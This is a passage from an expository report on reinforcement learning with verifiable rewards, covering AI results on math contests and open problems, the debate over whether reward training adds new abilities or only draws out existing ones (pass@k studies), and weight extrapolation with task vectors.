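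|---|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% | Gold-medal level |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% | Gold-medal level |
| Putnam 2024 | 11 of 12 | 98.3% (118 of 120) | Best human score: 90 of 120 |

On the Putnam, the model beat the best human entrant by 28 points. The conditions were very unequal, since students have six hours and no computer, while the model could write more than 8,000 drafts of a single proof. The contest took place almost a year before DeepSeek published the result, so the model's training text may have included solutions. But the model also did well on the IMO, which was held only four months before publication.

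The result also qualifies the previous evidence about learned rewards. The policy trained hard against a learned grader, and the mathematicians who marked its Putnam proofs still gave them a higher total than any student had earned. Mathematical proofs probably suit this method unusually well, because a flaw may take hours to find but is much easier to confirm once someone has pointed it out. A judgment that a joke isn't funny can't be confirmed in the same way.

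### Two open problems in 2026

Open problems are a stricter test than contest problems, which someone already knows how to solve. To solve an open problem, a model has to outdo every mathematician who has tried it.

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the maximum grows only barely faster than n, as the number of such pairs does in a suitably scaled square grid. Nobody had substantially improved on his grid construction in 80 years when OpenAI (2026) announced in May that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. The model's proof gives arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs, for some fixed δ greater than zero. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that δ can be 0.014.

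People did little to guide the model. OpenAI gave it the problem as one of a collection of Erdős's questions. Alon, Bloom and seven other mathematicians write in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* that the model produced the mathematics "in one shot", and that people then improved the presentation with the help of Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. One of the nine, the Fields medalist Timothy Gowers, calls the problem the first famous open problem that AI has solved without human intervention.

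OpenAI describes the model as a general-purpose reasoning model that it hadn't trained specifically for mathematics, though the training may still have included some mathematics. OpenAI doesn't explain in the announcement how it trained the model, so the result can't be credited to reinforcement learning in particular.

The mathematicians offer other explanations. Thomas Bloom notes that a person would have had to spend a long time trying to disprove something most experts believed, stick with a generalization of Erdős's grid that looked unpromising, and know the relevant parts of algebraic number theory. The model combined "superhuman levels of patience" with very broad technical knowledge. Gowers was relieved that the model had found a counterexample and not a proof, because he could more easily imagine many attempts and some luck producing a counterexample. He suspects that an expert would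 have needed only a few short hints to find this one, but he still expects AI to solve many problems that won't look easy in hindsight.

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is about the zeros of a function that helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* reported that an unreleased version of Claude had tried to prove it and failed. The attempt showed that at least 67.2% of the zeros behave as the hypothesis predicts, up from the previous bound of 41.6%. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a full proof in 17 million lines of Lean that he had found with Claude.

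Alpöge contributed much more to his result with Claude than OpenAI's staff had to the unit distance result. He was combining two ideas in a simplified setting, and steered Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that from there "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The timeline of the work covers about six weeks and begins with a result that OpenAI had announced in October. Alpöge's account covers the mathematics but not the role reinforcement learning played in training Claude.

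A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent checkers had accepted it. The communities also made sure that the code proved the right theorem. People had already written a formal statement of the hypothesis for Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, as *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes. Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched this statement exactly. Without that step, a valid proof of a slightly different claim could have passed every other check.

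Mathematicians certified the proof before they understood it. Reading it at one line per second without a break would take more than six months. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page guide to the argument, written with the help of AI, but it still assumes 13 of the steps and relies on the Lean code to prove them. Silver and Sutton describe a ceiling on human-rated agents, which can't discover strategies their raters fail to appreciate. The proof is direct evidence about that ceiling, because it shows that a proof checker can approve a strategy no human appreciates yet.

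*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) also reports other successes. It says that OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the most prestigious in mathematics, in September and released 706 significant results at once in October. Williams also mentions a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. The draft is unfinished, but it is a reminder that being first to solve a problem doesn't show how far ahead of people a model is.

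### Work without a cheap check

The same generation of models does worse at ordinary office work. The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and grades the results by the standards it applies to people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average.

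A month later, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the group's standard for an employee on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor at analyzing a data center. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. DeepSeek had found a similar weakness in its prover and trained against it, but DeepSeek had a grader that could detect when the prover misjudged its own work.

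Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Epoch's tests are better evidence that the chasm exists than that it is growing, since the top score rose from 65% to 82% between October and November.

### Is the reward the reason?

One explanation of this pattern is that models surpass people first where developers have a reliable reward. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, wrote after the Riemann proof that the methods behind it should "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", as Mowshowitz reports. But mathematics also differs from research planning in other ways, which might help explain the pattern.

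A reliable checker isn't enough to take a model beyond human level. AlphaProof had one and won only silver. DeepSeek's Lean model had one and solved 7% of PutnamBench. DeepSeek's later model did far better on a recent Putnam, using a learned grader, a stronger base model and a lot of computing. Programs can also test software, yet Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record on Epoch's mathematics index but scored 164 on its software index, behind Fable 5.1's 167.

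Data could be part of the answer. The broad knowledge that Bloom and Gowers emphasize presumably comes largely from the mathematical literature, which is enormous and unusually free of errors. However, people have also written a great deal about management and design. The effect of data is also hard to separate from that of the reward, because a checker lets developers generate more data. AlphaProof would have learned much less from its 80 million statements without a way to check its proofs.

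Results also depend on how much computing power a model uses when it works on a problem. AlphaProof ran for days, DeepSeekMath-V2 wrote thousands of drafts, and OpenAI studied how often its models solved the unit distance problem with different amounts of computing. But thousands of drafts are useful only if something can pick out the good ones. A model that rates its own report above a better one by a person could write 8,000 reports and still submit a poor one. Extra computing therefore helps most on tasks where checking is reliable, and part of the gain is due to the checking.

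Length alone is a weaker explanation, since a 17-million-line proof is longer than anything Epoch asked for. Whether a model can find its mistakes along the way may matter more. If each step of a task has a 99% chance of being right, the chance of getting 100 steps in a row right is only 37%. In Lean, the checker rejects a bad step immediately and the model can try again. In a research plan, an early misjudgment may go unnoticed until someone has carried out the plan, or may never be noticed at all.

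Part of the contrast also comes from how people score the results. Daniel Litt, another of the nine mathematicians, observes that the best independent AI mathematics has come from working through whole lists of problems and solving some of them. This resembles pass@k, with problems in place of attempts, because one success makes news and the failures matter little. Epoch instead averages over every task, as an employer would. If mathematicians graded a model on every open problem they gave it, its average would look much worse than its best results.

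None of the 2026 results can separate these causes, because reward, data and computing all changed together. The rubric experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues came closer because it changed only the grader. Far more of the model's newly earned credit held up with the strong grader than with the weak one, so the quality of the reward had a large effect by itself. However, the answers still became less accurate, and nobody compared the model with people.

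## Does reinforcement learning add ability or draw out what is there?

A model that solves a problem only after reward training may have learned something new. Or it may have been able to solve the problem all along, but so rarely that a single attempt almost always failed. To tell these cases apart, researchers give the original model many more attempts and see whether it catches up. The answer affects how far reward training can take a model, since a skill that training only draws out must already be in the original model.

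### Base models catch up with more attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the best-known comparison of this kind in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they mainly compared Llama 3.1 8B and three sizes of Qwen2.5, from 7 to 32 billion parameters, with versions of the same models that other groups had trained with RLVR. They sampled up to 1,024 answers to each problem on six benchmarks, ranging from school arithmetic to the AIME.

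The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models gained more from extra attempts. They caught up between tens and hundreds of attempts, depending on the benchmark, and then pulled ahead. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. Programming tasks and problems with pictures showed the same pattern.

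Yue and colleagues also trained the smallest Qwen model themselves, using GRPO on competition problems, and followed both measures as training went on:

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
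| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The model became four times as likely to solve a training problem on its first attempt, but the share of problems it could solve within 256 attempts fell slightly. Five other training algorithms gave similar results.

A short calculation shows how both can happen. Suppose a base model has a 0.001 chance of solving a certain problem on each attempt. Its pass@1 is 0.1%, which looks like complete failure. With 1,024 attempts, the chance of at least one success is

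1 − (1 − 0.001)^1024 ≈ 64%

If training raises a model's chance of solving a problem from 0.001 to 0.9 per attempt, its single-attempt accuracy rises 900-fold. But the base model would already have solved the problem at least once in most batches of 1,024 attempts, so training need not have introduced a new solution.

Take two such problems, and suppose training raises the chance of success to 90% on one and lowers it to zero on the other. Average pass@1 rises from 0.1% to 45%, while average pass@1024 falls from 64% to 50%. A trained model can therefore be far more useful than its base model and still solve fewer problems when each gets many attempts at every problem.

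Yue and colleagues found signs that reinforcement learning draws out abilities the base model already has. The 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of them among those 23. On two AIME problems that the researchers examined closely, the base model was about as likely to write the trained model's solutions as its own more typical answers.

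*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result for school arithmetic. It examines 29 problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. But the paper also describes a run in which accuracy seemed to have stopped improving, and 2,000 more training steps raised it from 30% to 41%. The paper describes this as a modest gain in reasoning, separate from a much larger improvement in formatting.

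Distillation, in which a model imitates a stronger model's solutions, had a different effect from RLVR. Yue and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1. The model solved clearly more problems than its base model however many attempts the two were given, as one would expect if imitation had taught it methods it lacked.

### Why training stalls on the hardest problems

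Part of the explanation is that, under GRPO, a question teaches the model nothing when every answer in the group earns the same reward. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, work out what this means for a very hard problem on which all G answers fail. Every reward equals the group's mean of 0, so every advantage A_i is 0. (The standard deviation in the denominator is also 0, so the software adds a small constant to avoid dividing by zero.) The reward's contribution to the update is

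A_1 ∇log π(y_1 | x) + … + A_G ∇log π(y_G | x)

where ∇log π(y_i | x) is the direction in which the weights would have to move to make answer y_i more likely. With every advantage at zero, the whole sum is zero, however many answers the model wrote.

If each attempt has a chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that a group contains both successes and failures is

1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G

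GRPO learns from a problem only when a group of sampled answers includes both right and wrong ones. If each answer has probability p of being right, the chance of this with 16 answers per group is almost 100% when p is 0.5, about 15% when p is 0.01, and 1.6% when p is 0.001. When p is 0.001, training would have to visit a problem about 63 times, on average, to learn anything from it. When p is one in 100,000, it would take more than 6,000 visits. GRPO therefore learns most slowly from problems the model almost never solves, which are the ones that would extend its range the most.

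Reinforcement learning can widen the range of problems a model can solve, because practice on easier problems can raise its chance of solving a harder one until some attempts succeed. AlphaProof relied on this when it trained on easier variants of an olympiad problem it couldn't solve.

*Select and Improve* (2026) tested how far such transfer goes, using two types of artificial problems. On problems of two to five steps, the researchers taught one model to reason forward from the start, another to reason backward from the goal, and a third to do both. Reinforcement learning then extended these skills to problems of six to nine steps. But accuracy leveled off at about 60% for the forward-only model and about 50% for the backward-only model. Each kept improving on one type of problem and made almost no progress on the other. The model with both methods did better because training could teach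 it which one to use. In this experiment, reinforcement learning made methods the models already knew work on harder problems, but it didn't teach them a method they lacked.

### A few choices make most of the difference

*Sparse but Critical* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers token by token before and after reinforcement learning. The base and trained models gave almost the same probabilities at 83% to 98% of positions, depending on the training recipe. Where they differed, training had mostly moved probability among tokens that were already likely. Supervised fine-tuning changed many more positions. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) likewise concludes that RLVR changes the probabilities of a model's outputs but not how it represents arithmetic errors internally.

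Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, measured how much of the improvement comes from these few positions. They used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model and the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. GRPO training had raised the model's single-attempt accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers then had the base model write the answers, but used the trained model's choice wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, raised accuracy to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain from training.

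All of these answers began with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening. When the researchers made the base model start with that word and write everything else, accuracy rose to 13.2%. That one word recovered 35% of the gain, perhaps because it leads into a more careful style of answer. The later replacements added another 5.2 points. Inserting the base model's own top choice at the points of disagreement raised accuracy only to 14.7%, so most of the later benefit came from the trained model's particular choices rather than from less randomness.

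Simple rules didn't reproduce those choices. The trained model wrote "Wait" about six times per answer, often before checking its work, while the base model hardly ever did. Forcing the base model to write "Wait" at fixed cues cut its accuracy to 4.5%. Zhang and colleagues also examined successful answers to problems that the base model had failed 16 times in a row. Three quarters of the replacements in those answers were ordinary changes of wording, and fewer than 3% were opening words or words like "Wait". Training seems to have taught the model when a check is useful, which a rule about a single word can't capture.

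If training only strengthens what the base model already prefers, it should be possible to get the same effect without training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, proposed a way to do this called power sampling. It draws whole answers with probability proportional to

p(y)^α

where p(y) is the probability that the base model gives answer y, and α is greater than 1. Raising probabilities to a power makes likely answers more dominant. Lowering the temperature does something similar, but only for one token at a time. Suppose a model's likeliest answer starts with the word A and has probability 40%, while three other answers start with B and have 20% each. With α = 2, power sampling chooses the A answer 57% of the time. The equivalent low temperature chooses B as the first word 69% of the time, because it looks at the total for B without asking how good any single continuation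 is.

Computing these probabilities exactly would mean comparing every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate them. Their program writes part of an answer, picks a random point in it, and rewrites everything after that point. It then compares the probabilities of the two versions to decide whether to keep the new one, and repeats the process many times. They report that power sampling, which needs no reward, nearly matched GRPO on MATH500, a standard mathematics benchmark, and could beat it on tasks unlike those in GRPO's training.

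Zhang and colleagues tested power sampling with Karan and Du's settings, measuring the gain from training against the base model always choosing its likeliest token. On the harder AIME problems, power sampling recovered none of that gain. On MATH500, it recovered between 18% and 27%, depending on the model. The failure on the AIME may be partly due to the approximation. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sample Where You Struggle* that the standard procedure explores alternatives slowly because it picks the points to rewrite at random, and many of them are tokens that are hardly in doubt. In Zhang and colleagues' test, power sampling also left more answers unfinished within the length limit. Still, the result makes it harder to argue that RLVR merely exaggerates the base model's existing preferences.

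The 4% figure can also mislead. In one answer to a problem the base model had always failed, about 240 replacements changed the text. Most probably didn't matter. But suppose 10 did, and the base model had an even chance of getting each one right. It would get all 10 right about once in 1,024 attempts, much like the problem with a 0.001 chance of success. If 40 mattered, it would succeed about once in a trillion attempts. Each choice would be ordinary for the base model, but the complete solution would be out of reach in practice. Small changes to single tokens are therefore compatible with either side of the dispute.

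### Problems that only the trained model solves

The main challenge to Yue and colleagues came from ProRL, a 2025 project in which Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for an unusually long time. The model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions. To keep its answers from becoming too alike, they used a KL penalty and periodically replaced the reference model. They concluded that prolonged training expands what a model can solve. According to *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), the ProRL team argued that base models catch up only in specialized areas where they were already well trained.

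Wu and colleagues, four of whom also worked on ProRL, tested this claim with up to 16,384 attempts per problem. Across about 3,400 questions, the second ProRL model solved 48 that its starting model never solved, but failed to solve 175 that the starting model had solved. Of the 48 gains, 39 were outside mathematics, which partly supports the idea that training adds more in less familiar areas.

Results varied widely between puzzles. On a hard graph-coloring task, the first ProRL model solved 96% of the problems on a single attempt, compared with 12% for its starting model, but with 2,048 attempts both solved all of them. On a task about counting animals' legs, ProRL solved 28% on one attempt and the starting model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL solved 30% and the starting model 40%. On three other puzzles, ProRL kept its lead up to the largest number of attempts tested. All the other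 trained models that Wu and colleagues compared this way, with up to 14 billion parameters, also lost more problems than they gained.

RLVR sometimes reaches problems that were out of the starting model's range, but averages can hide this. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that a base model had failed to solve in 256 attempts. A noticeable share became solvable during ordinary training, but other problems dropped out and offset the gain. Limiting updates to problems with no success in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) gives a similar explanation for the conflicting results. Learning hard problems can widen a model's range while making it forget easier ones. The model forgets little on unfamiliar kinds of tasks, so the gain shows up in pass@k,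 but in heavily trained areas forgetting hides the gain.

Larger models may have more to gain from reinforcement learning. *Ring-Zero* (2026) describes using it on a trillion-parameter base model without prior supervised fine-tuning. Early in training, single-attempt accuracy (pass@1) and the share of problems the model could solve in 1,024 attempts (pass@1024) rose together. Later, pass@1024 leveled off while pass@1 kept climbing. *Ring-Zero* interprets this as a phase of discovery followed by a phase of increasing reliability.

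*Ring-Zero* nevertheless calls the knowledge from pretraining "a rigid upper bound", arguing that reinforcement learning can't invent a mathematical concept missing from the pretraining data. The experiment doesn't establish this. A plateau shows that one training run stopped finding new solutions, which could also be due to the problems it trained on, its limit on answer length or the zero-advantage effect. Even if reinforcement learning can't invent concepts, a model could make discoveries by combining known ones in new ways, as mathematicians often do.

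*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) suggests treating three tasks separately: preserving rare solutions, strengthening reliable ones and discovering new ones. Ordinary RLVR mainly strengthens reliable solutions. For discovery, the paper recommends adding something else, such as search, tools, a curriculum or a stronger model's solutions.

### Adding a teacher

Cai and colleagues combined the last two of these. They first gave a model 256 attempts at each training problem to find the ones it solved rarely or never. A teacher then wrote solutions to between 20 and 43 of these problems, and the model learned to imitate those solutions. Finally, they used GRPO to train the model on a wider set of problems, chosen so that it could solve enough of them. They repeated the whole cycle three times.

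When every answer in a group fails, every answer's advantage is zero, and reinforcement learning has nothing to learn from. If a teacher raises the model's chance of solving a problem from practically zero to 1%, a group of 16 answers has a 15% chance of containing a success, and reinforcement learning can take over from there.

Across five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and three benchmarks, the new method raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the starting models. Ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The new method solved 226 of the 538 cases in which a starting model had failed a problem in all 256 attempts. It failed in 38 cases that the starting models had solved, a far better ratio of gains to losses than ProRL's.

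However, the starting scores are suspiciously low. One of the models was a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, yet it solved none of the 2024 AIME problems on a single attempt. Cai and colleagues' Qwen3-8B also scored 0% on that contest, while Zhang and colleagues measured 20% for the base version of the same model. The prompt, the length limit or another test condition may have held the starting models back. If so, some of the 9.8 points could come from learning to finish an answer in the expected form.

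Whether the method counts as self-improvement depends on the teacher. Cai and colleagues say the method let models move beyond their own limits, but they don't name the teacher. If it was a stronger model, the student may only have been catching up with it, and a developer couldn't use the method in the same way on the strongest model in the world. They also didn't test the teacher's solutions without the reinforcement learning, or the curriculum without the teacher, so it isn't clear which part produced the gain.

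A comparison by Wu and colleagues suggests that worked solutions may matter most. They trained one 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate worked solutions and another by reinforcement learning on the same problems. With 256 attempts per problem, the model trained by imitation solved at least as many problems as the base model on all six benchmarks. The model trained by reinforcement learning solved fewer than the base model on four of them.

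A few dozen solutions are still very little help compared with the hundreds of thousands that developers use for ordinary distillation. If a teacher only has to provide the first example of a method, people could provide it, and reinforcement learning might then take the model past human level at that method. Cai and colleagues' results are compatible with this possibility but don't test it, because their models remained weak and they didn't compare the models with people.

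### What pass@k can't settle

Pass@k counts every correct final answer, including lucky guesses. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right on each attempt. With 256 attempts per problem, it would get about 23% of the problems right at least once, and with 1,024 attempts, about 64%. A base model that writes varied, careless answers could get part of its high pass@k this way.

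To check whether the models had reached correct answers by luck, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems each model had solved. On school arithmetic, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the AIME, after they removed problems that were easy to guess, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. Luck can't explain the results for code either, because a program almost never passes a full set of tests by accident. The base models' lead is therefore probably real, though its exact size on the AIME is uncertain.

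A model may not have reached its answer through the reasoning it wrote, even if that reasoning looks sound. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on 40 kinds of puzzle. They cut its reasoning short at different points and checked whether its answer changed. After RLVR, the answer depended less on the reasoning than before on 19 of the 40. For tasks where the reasoning ended up mattering very little, training the model to answer directly improved accuracy about as much as RLVR did. A higher pass@k on such tasks doesn't necessarily mean that the model's reasoning has improved.

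A model that fails 256 times in a row could still have a success rate of up to about 1.2%, using the usual 95% confidence limit, so some of the problems that a trained model seems to gain may have been within the base model's range all along. Chance can also create apparent gains and losses between identical models. If two such models each have a 1 in 256 chance of solving a problem on each attempt, each will solve it within 256 attempts about 63% of the time, so one will often succeed where the other fails. But chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses, so it can't explain why ProRL lost 175 problems and gained only 48.

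More attempts would reduce the uncertainty but wouldn't end the dispute. Wu and colleagues explain that a language model gives every possible token, and therefore every possible answer, a probability above zero. Yue and colleagues concede that even picking tokens at random would produce a correct solution, given an astronomically large number of attempts. In that sense no training could add a new answer, so the line between adding ability and drawing it out has to depend on how many attempts are practical.

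Pass@k also understates what training adds when no program can pick out the successes. If a base model writes one excellent business plan in 1,000, training it to write one that good on the first try would add a great deal in practice, even if pass@1000 stayed the same.

### Drawing out ability can still take a model past people

On the strictest reading of Yue and colleagues' results, RLVR never produces a solution that the base model couldn't have found in a practical number of attempts. If that is right, the trained model can't do better than the base model's best answers, but it can still do better than people when those answers are above human level.

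A model's best answers can be far better than its typical ones. Suppose a model writes exactly as well as human writers, and a perfect judge picks the best of its n answers. The chance that this answer beats m human answers, each from a different writer, is n/(n + m), which is 91% for 1,024 model answers and 100 writers. If training taught the model to give answers of that quality on its first attempt, it would have drawn out an ability the model already had, and the model would have outperformed nearly all of those writers.

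The AIME offers a more modest example with a real model. The small Qwen base model that Yue and colleagues tested could solve 23 of the 30 problems from 2024, or 77%, at least once. DeepSeek's R1-Zero scored about the same with single attempts, well above the average entrant. If training could make the Qwen model solve all 23 reliably, it would also outscore the average entrant, even if a few of its successes were lucky. Actual training falls well short of this. On the competition problems in Yue and colleagues' experiments, the trained models' single-attempt accuracy was more than 40 percentage points below the share the base model could solve in 256 attempts.

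The average contest entrant is a low standard, and none of these experiments compared a base model's rarest answers with the work of experts. The unit distance problem is a stricter test, although OpenAI hasn't disclosed how it trained the model that solved it. If that training included reinforcement learning, the model outdid people whether the training drew out a proof the base model could already have produced or added something the base model lacked. Thomas Bloom described the proof as a patient combination of known techniques, which also fits the idea of a long chain of fairly ordinary choices that are very unlikely to occur together.

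Lee's conjecture therefore doesn't require reinforcement learning to create new abilities. But if training only draws out abilities the base model already has, his argument applies only up to the level of that model's best answers. Once the model gives those answers every time, there are no better ones to reinforce, and further progress needs a better base model or another source of solutions that the model couldn't have found by itself.

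## Task vectors: what the weights show about reward training

Pass@k evaluates only a model's answers, but changes in the model's weights are also evidence of what reward training adds. Lee mentioned task vectors alongside RLHF without citing a source. He was probably referring to *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues), which came out in December 2022, a few weeks before his note.

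### A skill as a difference between weights

Ilharco and colleagues take a task vector, the change that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights, and add it to a compatible model after multiplying it by a scale λ:

new weights = old weights + λ × task vector

Suppose a model had only two weights, 1.0 and 2.0, and fine-tuning changed them to 1.2 and 1.9. The task vector is the change, (0.2, −0.1). Adding it to the original weights with a scale of 1 gives the fine-tuned model, and a scale of 0.5 gives the halfway point, (1.1, 1.95). A scale of 1.5 goes past the fine-tuned model to (1.3, 1.85), a point that training never reached. A scale of −1 moves the opposite way, to (0.8, 2.1).

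Subtracting a task vector can reduce a behavior. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic internet comments, then subtracted a scaled version of the resulting vector from the original model. The share of toxic texts among 1,000 samples fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, and the model still predicted Wikipedia articles almost as well as before. A random vector of the same size had no effect on toxicity, so the direction of the change matters as well as its size.

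Adding task vectors can combine skills in one model. The researchers fine-tuned copies of CLIP, a model that classifies images, on eight tasks such as reading traffic signs and recognizing land use from satellite photographs. A single model with two of the vectors added kept an average of 98.9% of the accuracy of the two separate fine-tuned copies. With all eight added, the best model kept 91.2%, while ordinary training on all eight tasks together reached 99.4%. The vectors for different tasks were nearly at right angles, which may be why they interfered so little.

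The result closest to Lee's subject involved four language tasks, including judging whether a sentence is grammatical and whether a film review is positive. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned T5 on each task. They then tried adding vectors from 427 other fine-tuned models published online, and kept whichever helped most on held-out examples. The average score rose from 78.1 to 78.6, with gains of 0.2 to 0.8 points on individual tasks.

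The paper is weak support for Lee's conjecture. None of these experiments compared a model with people, and the fine-tuning was supervised, so the vectors reflect what models learned from examples and not from a reward. The researchers also searched only scales between 0 and 1, so they never tested whether a model gets better at a task when its weights are moved past their fine-tuned values. The paper does suggest that a skill can correspond to a direction in the space of weights. If so, a developer might hope to give a model more of the skill than training did by moving its weights further in that direction. Lee doesn't make this argument, but later researchers tested the idea.

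### Stepping past the trained weights

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, applied it to models that had been through preference training. Their method, ExPO, starts from the change that this training made to the supervised fine-tuned model and adds a bit more of it:

extrapolated weights = trained weights + α × (trained weights − SFT weights)

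Setting α = 0.5 is the same as using a scale of 1.5 in the two-weight example. The method takes no further training, but someone has to try several values of α and pick one.

If quality was still rising when training stopped, moving the weights slightly further in the direction training had moved them should raise it again. Zheng and colleagues think preference training often stops before quality peaks, because the KL penalty and similar terms hold the model close to where it started. The argument applies only to small steps and can't be used to estimate how far away the peak is.

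ExPO was tested on twelve published models with 1.8 billion to 70 billion parameters, using values of α up to 0.5. All twelve improved on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which GPT-4 chooses between a model's answers and GPT-4's own. After a correction for answer length, their win rates rose by 0.3 to 4.5 percentage points. The largest gain took a 70-billion-parameter model from 21.2% to 25.7%.

Zheng and colleagues showed how much the starting direction matters in a controlled experiment. They trained copies of one 7-billion-parameter model on different shares of a set of 61,000 preference pairs, then extrapolated each copy's weights. The table gives the length-corrected win rates. Before any preference training, the model won 8.7% of comparisons.

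| Share of the preference data | After training | After extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.1% | 14.7% |
| 10% | 10.4% | 16.3% |
| 20% | 12.9% | 21.3% |
| 40% | 14.6% | 16.6% |
| 100% | 17.3% | 20.2% |

A model trained on a fifth of the data and then extrapolated did better than one trained on all of it, but extrapolation helped the model trained on 40% much less. Zheng and colleagues suspect that this model had learned to write longer answers, because the preferred answers in the data were usually longer. Even a very small α made its answers much longer without a lasting gain in quality. Extrapolation amplifies whatever the model learned in training, including a bias in the preferences, so it has much the same weakness as optimizing harder against a flawed reward model. Because GPT-4 judged these comparisons, they can't show that any model came closer to human level.

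The effect isn't limited to reward training, either. Zheng and colleagues found that extrapolating from a base model to its supervised fine-tuned version made the model worse, according to a reward model. But Lin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Extrapolation Merging*, tested this on four other models using standard benchmarks. The best extrapolated version of each model scored between 0.2 and 2.8 points higher on average than its best fine-tuned version. For the model that gained most, all of the improvement came from school arithmetic. Lin and colleagues chose the extrapolation scales on the same benchmarks they reported, which probably exaggerates the gains. Still, extrapolating along a direction learned purely by imitation seems to have improved the models somewhat, so successful extrapolation is poor evidence that a reward does something imitation can't.

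### Why RLVR moves the weights in nearly a straight line

Extrapolation works best if training moves the weights along a straight path at a steady pace. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, found that RLVR comes surprisingly close to this. They saved copies of models throughout training, plotted each weight against the number of training steps, and fitted a straight line. They measured the fit with R², the share of a weight's variation that the line accounts for, which is 1 if the weight moves in a perfectly straight line. (A number that wanders at random, with no trend at all, still gives an R² of about 0.44 on average.)

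In twelve RLVR runs, using models with up to 32 billion parameters and three training algorithms, the median R² of straight-line fits to the weights was between 0.73 and 0.87. In a supervised fine-tuning run it was 0.43. Wang and colleagues also took solutions that a base model had written for AIME problems and tracked the probability that each later copy of the model gave to the same tokens. The logarithms of these probabilities also followed nearly straight lines. Words like "wait" and "but" became steadily more probable, while the probabilities of digits in routine calculations hardly changed.

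The researchers first ruled out some obvious explanations for the straight lines. Weights that had changed by more than 5% moved in lines as straight as the rest, so the small size of most changes isn't the reason. The lines also stayed about as straight when the researchers replaced the usual optimizer, which smooths successive updates, with one that doesn't, and when they started from a base model without any supervised fine-tuning.

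Their own explanation is that the reward is noisy. RLVR gives every token in an answer the same credit, so it penalizes good steps when a later mistake spoils the answer and rewards bad steps when the model recovers from them. Most of these errors cancel out over many answers, leaving a push toward patterns that often appear in correct answers. That push keeps roughly the same direction throughout training. Rarer and subtler patterns get lost in the noise.

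Wang and colleagues also derive this result mathematically for a simplified version of GRPO. If p is the share of answers that are currently correct, each update is approximately

√( p / (1 − p) ) × v

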